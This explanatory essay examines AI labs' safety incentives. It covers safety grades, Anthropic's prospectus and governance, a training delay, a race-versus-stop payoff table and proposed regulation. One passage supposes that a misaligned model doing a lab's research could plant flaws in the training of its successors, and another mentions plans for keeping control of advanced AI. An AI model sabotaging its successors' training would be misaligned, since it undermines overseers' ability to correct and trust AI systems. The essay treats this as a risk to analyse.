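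But a rich lab can also raise its score by hiring more safety researchers, paying for outside tests and publishing long reports. Publishing matters a great deal because the graders relied on public documents and a survey. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. A secretive company might be safer than its grade suggests, but outsiders could not tell.

The grades also measure how well a company handles risk, not how much risk it creates. Suppose one lab prevents 90 per cent of the harm from a model that could do $20 billion of damage, and another prevents half the harm from a weaker model that could do $2 billion. The first lab deserves the better grade but still leaves $2 billion of expected damage, twice as much as the second. Anthropic could therefore be one of the most dangerous of the nine companies even if it is the most careful.

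No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The labs' scores differ much less from each other than from a good grade. Competitive pressure, which affects all the labs, could explain this, but the scores would also be low if nobody yet knew how to solve the problem.

Changes over time are a better test of whether financial strain weakens safety work. xAI fell from a D in the winter of 2025 to an F, even though it had merged with the much larger SpaceX in February 2026. If lack of money was limiting its safety work, the merger should have helped. The graders found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so its leaders' priorities are a more likely explanation. One company is too few to settle the question, and the graders stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the public learned about the Hugging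 Face incident.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, or S-1, gives some idea of how the company balances safety against growth. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore introduce flaws into the training of its successors.

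Such warnings are weak evidence of what a company believes, because firms list everything that might go wrong in case investors sue them later. Anthropic's statements about what it must do to succeed are more useful. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without it. He also thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

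Amodei has asked lawmakers to limit the same process. A lab that felt trapped in a race could sincerely do both, but Anthropic could also be telling investors and the public what each wants to hear. One way to tell is to watch whether Anthropic keeps supporting a limit when lawmakers are close to passing one.

Investors would find it hard to force Anthropic to move faster. According to Anthropic, a single special share gives its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Business partners hold most of the non-voting shares, so they cannot vote for a faster release either.

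This arrangement lets founders who understand the danger delay a model against shareholders' wishes, but it also prevents shareholders from replacing founders who are too confident in their own methods. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founder control may therefore reduce pressure from investors while making the founders' beliefs more important. It does not protect against financial strain, because the company must pay for compute regardless of how anyone votes.

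Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. If investors had mainly wanted speed, the price should have fallen, but rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful.

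Anthropic had just raised more than $90 billion, so it could also easily afford to wait. Seeing whether it accepted a similar delay in a year when revenue had fallen short would better test the financial strain explanation.

Reports differ about what Anthropic delayed. Nolan writes that it started training later, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that it paused the general release of new advanced models. Starting training later reduces the risk from the lab's own use of a powerful model, but pausing releases alone does not.

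### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development later, but not for an immediate pause. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the letter, thinks there is roughly a 40 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. He hopes a slower pace would give time for work such as outside audits and better methods of understanding what models are doing.

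Hammond says the leading US companies feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody raced. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees, arguing that the situation has become so dangerous that a lab should stop even if no other does, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to follow.

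Both could be reasoning correctly. Suppose, for example, that two labs are equally advanced, and each values leading at 100, following at 40 and a catastrophe at zero. If both race or both stop, each has an even chance of leading. If only one races, it leads, and the chance of catastrophe is half as high as if both raced. If neither races, there is no catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Both race | Stop while the rival races | Race while the rival stops | Both stop |
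|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 30 | 75 | 70 |
| 70% | 21 | 26 | 65 | 70 |

At 50 per cent, each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so Hammond is right. Above 60 per cent, each does better by stopping, so Irving is right at 70 per cent. Two labs facing the same competition could therefore behave differently because they disagreed about the danger, and a lab that underestimated it would keep racing after the other had stopped.

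In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the labs with employee-like access. He also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has unilaterally promised.

Critics call such proposals regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules for their own benefit. They are right that the costs would weigh more on smaller companies. A $50 million assessment would take 5 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $1 billion a year, but less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's. A speed limit could also help whichever lab was ahead by making it harder for rivals to catch up. But Anthropic writes in its safety policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would mostly affect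 the few labs with the strongest models. Such proposals could make the public safer even if they also serve the companies' interests.

OpenAI takes a similar position in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for labs to act together and for governments to change the labs' incentives. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies attach many conditions to their support for a pause. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that each could check. None has promised to stop first, and their proposals don't say what would start or end a pause.

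The most concrete agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Gan, they committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei says it encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

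Audits could still help, particularly at xAI, where the graders found little safety work. They would also produce records that make labs easier to compare. But an auditor can report that a lab has followed its own rules even when those rules let it relax its precautions because a rival did. For the accord to prevent labs from doing this, the signatories would have to agree on precautions that none of them could relax alone.

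Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its recent promises are not yet part of its formal safety policy. On December 2, two days after Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as the latest. The company has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.
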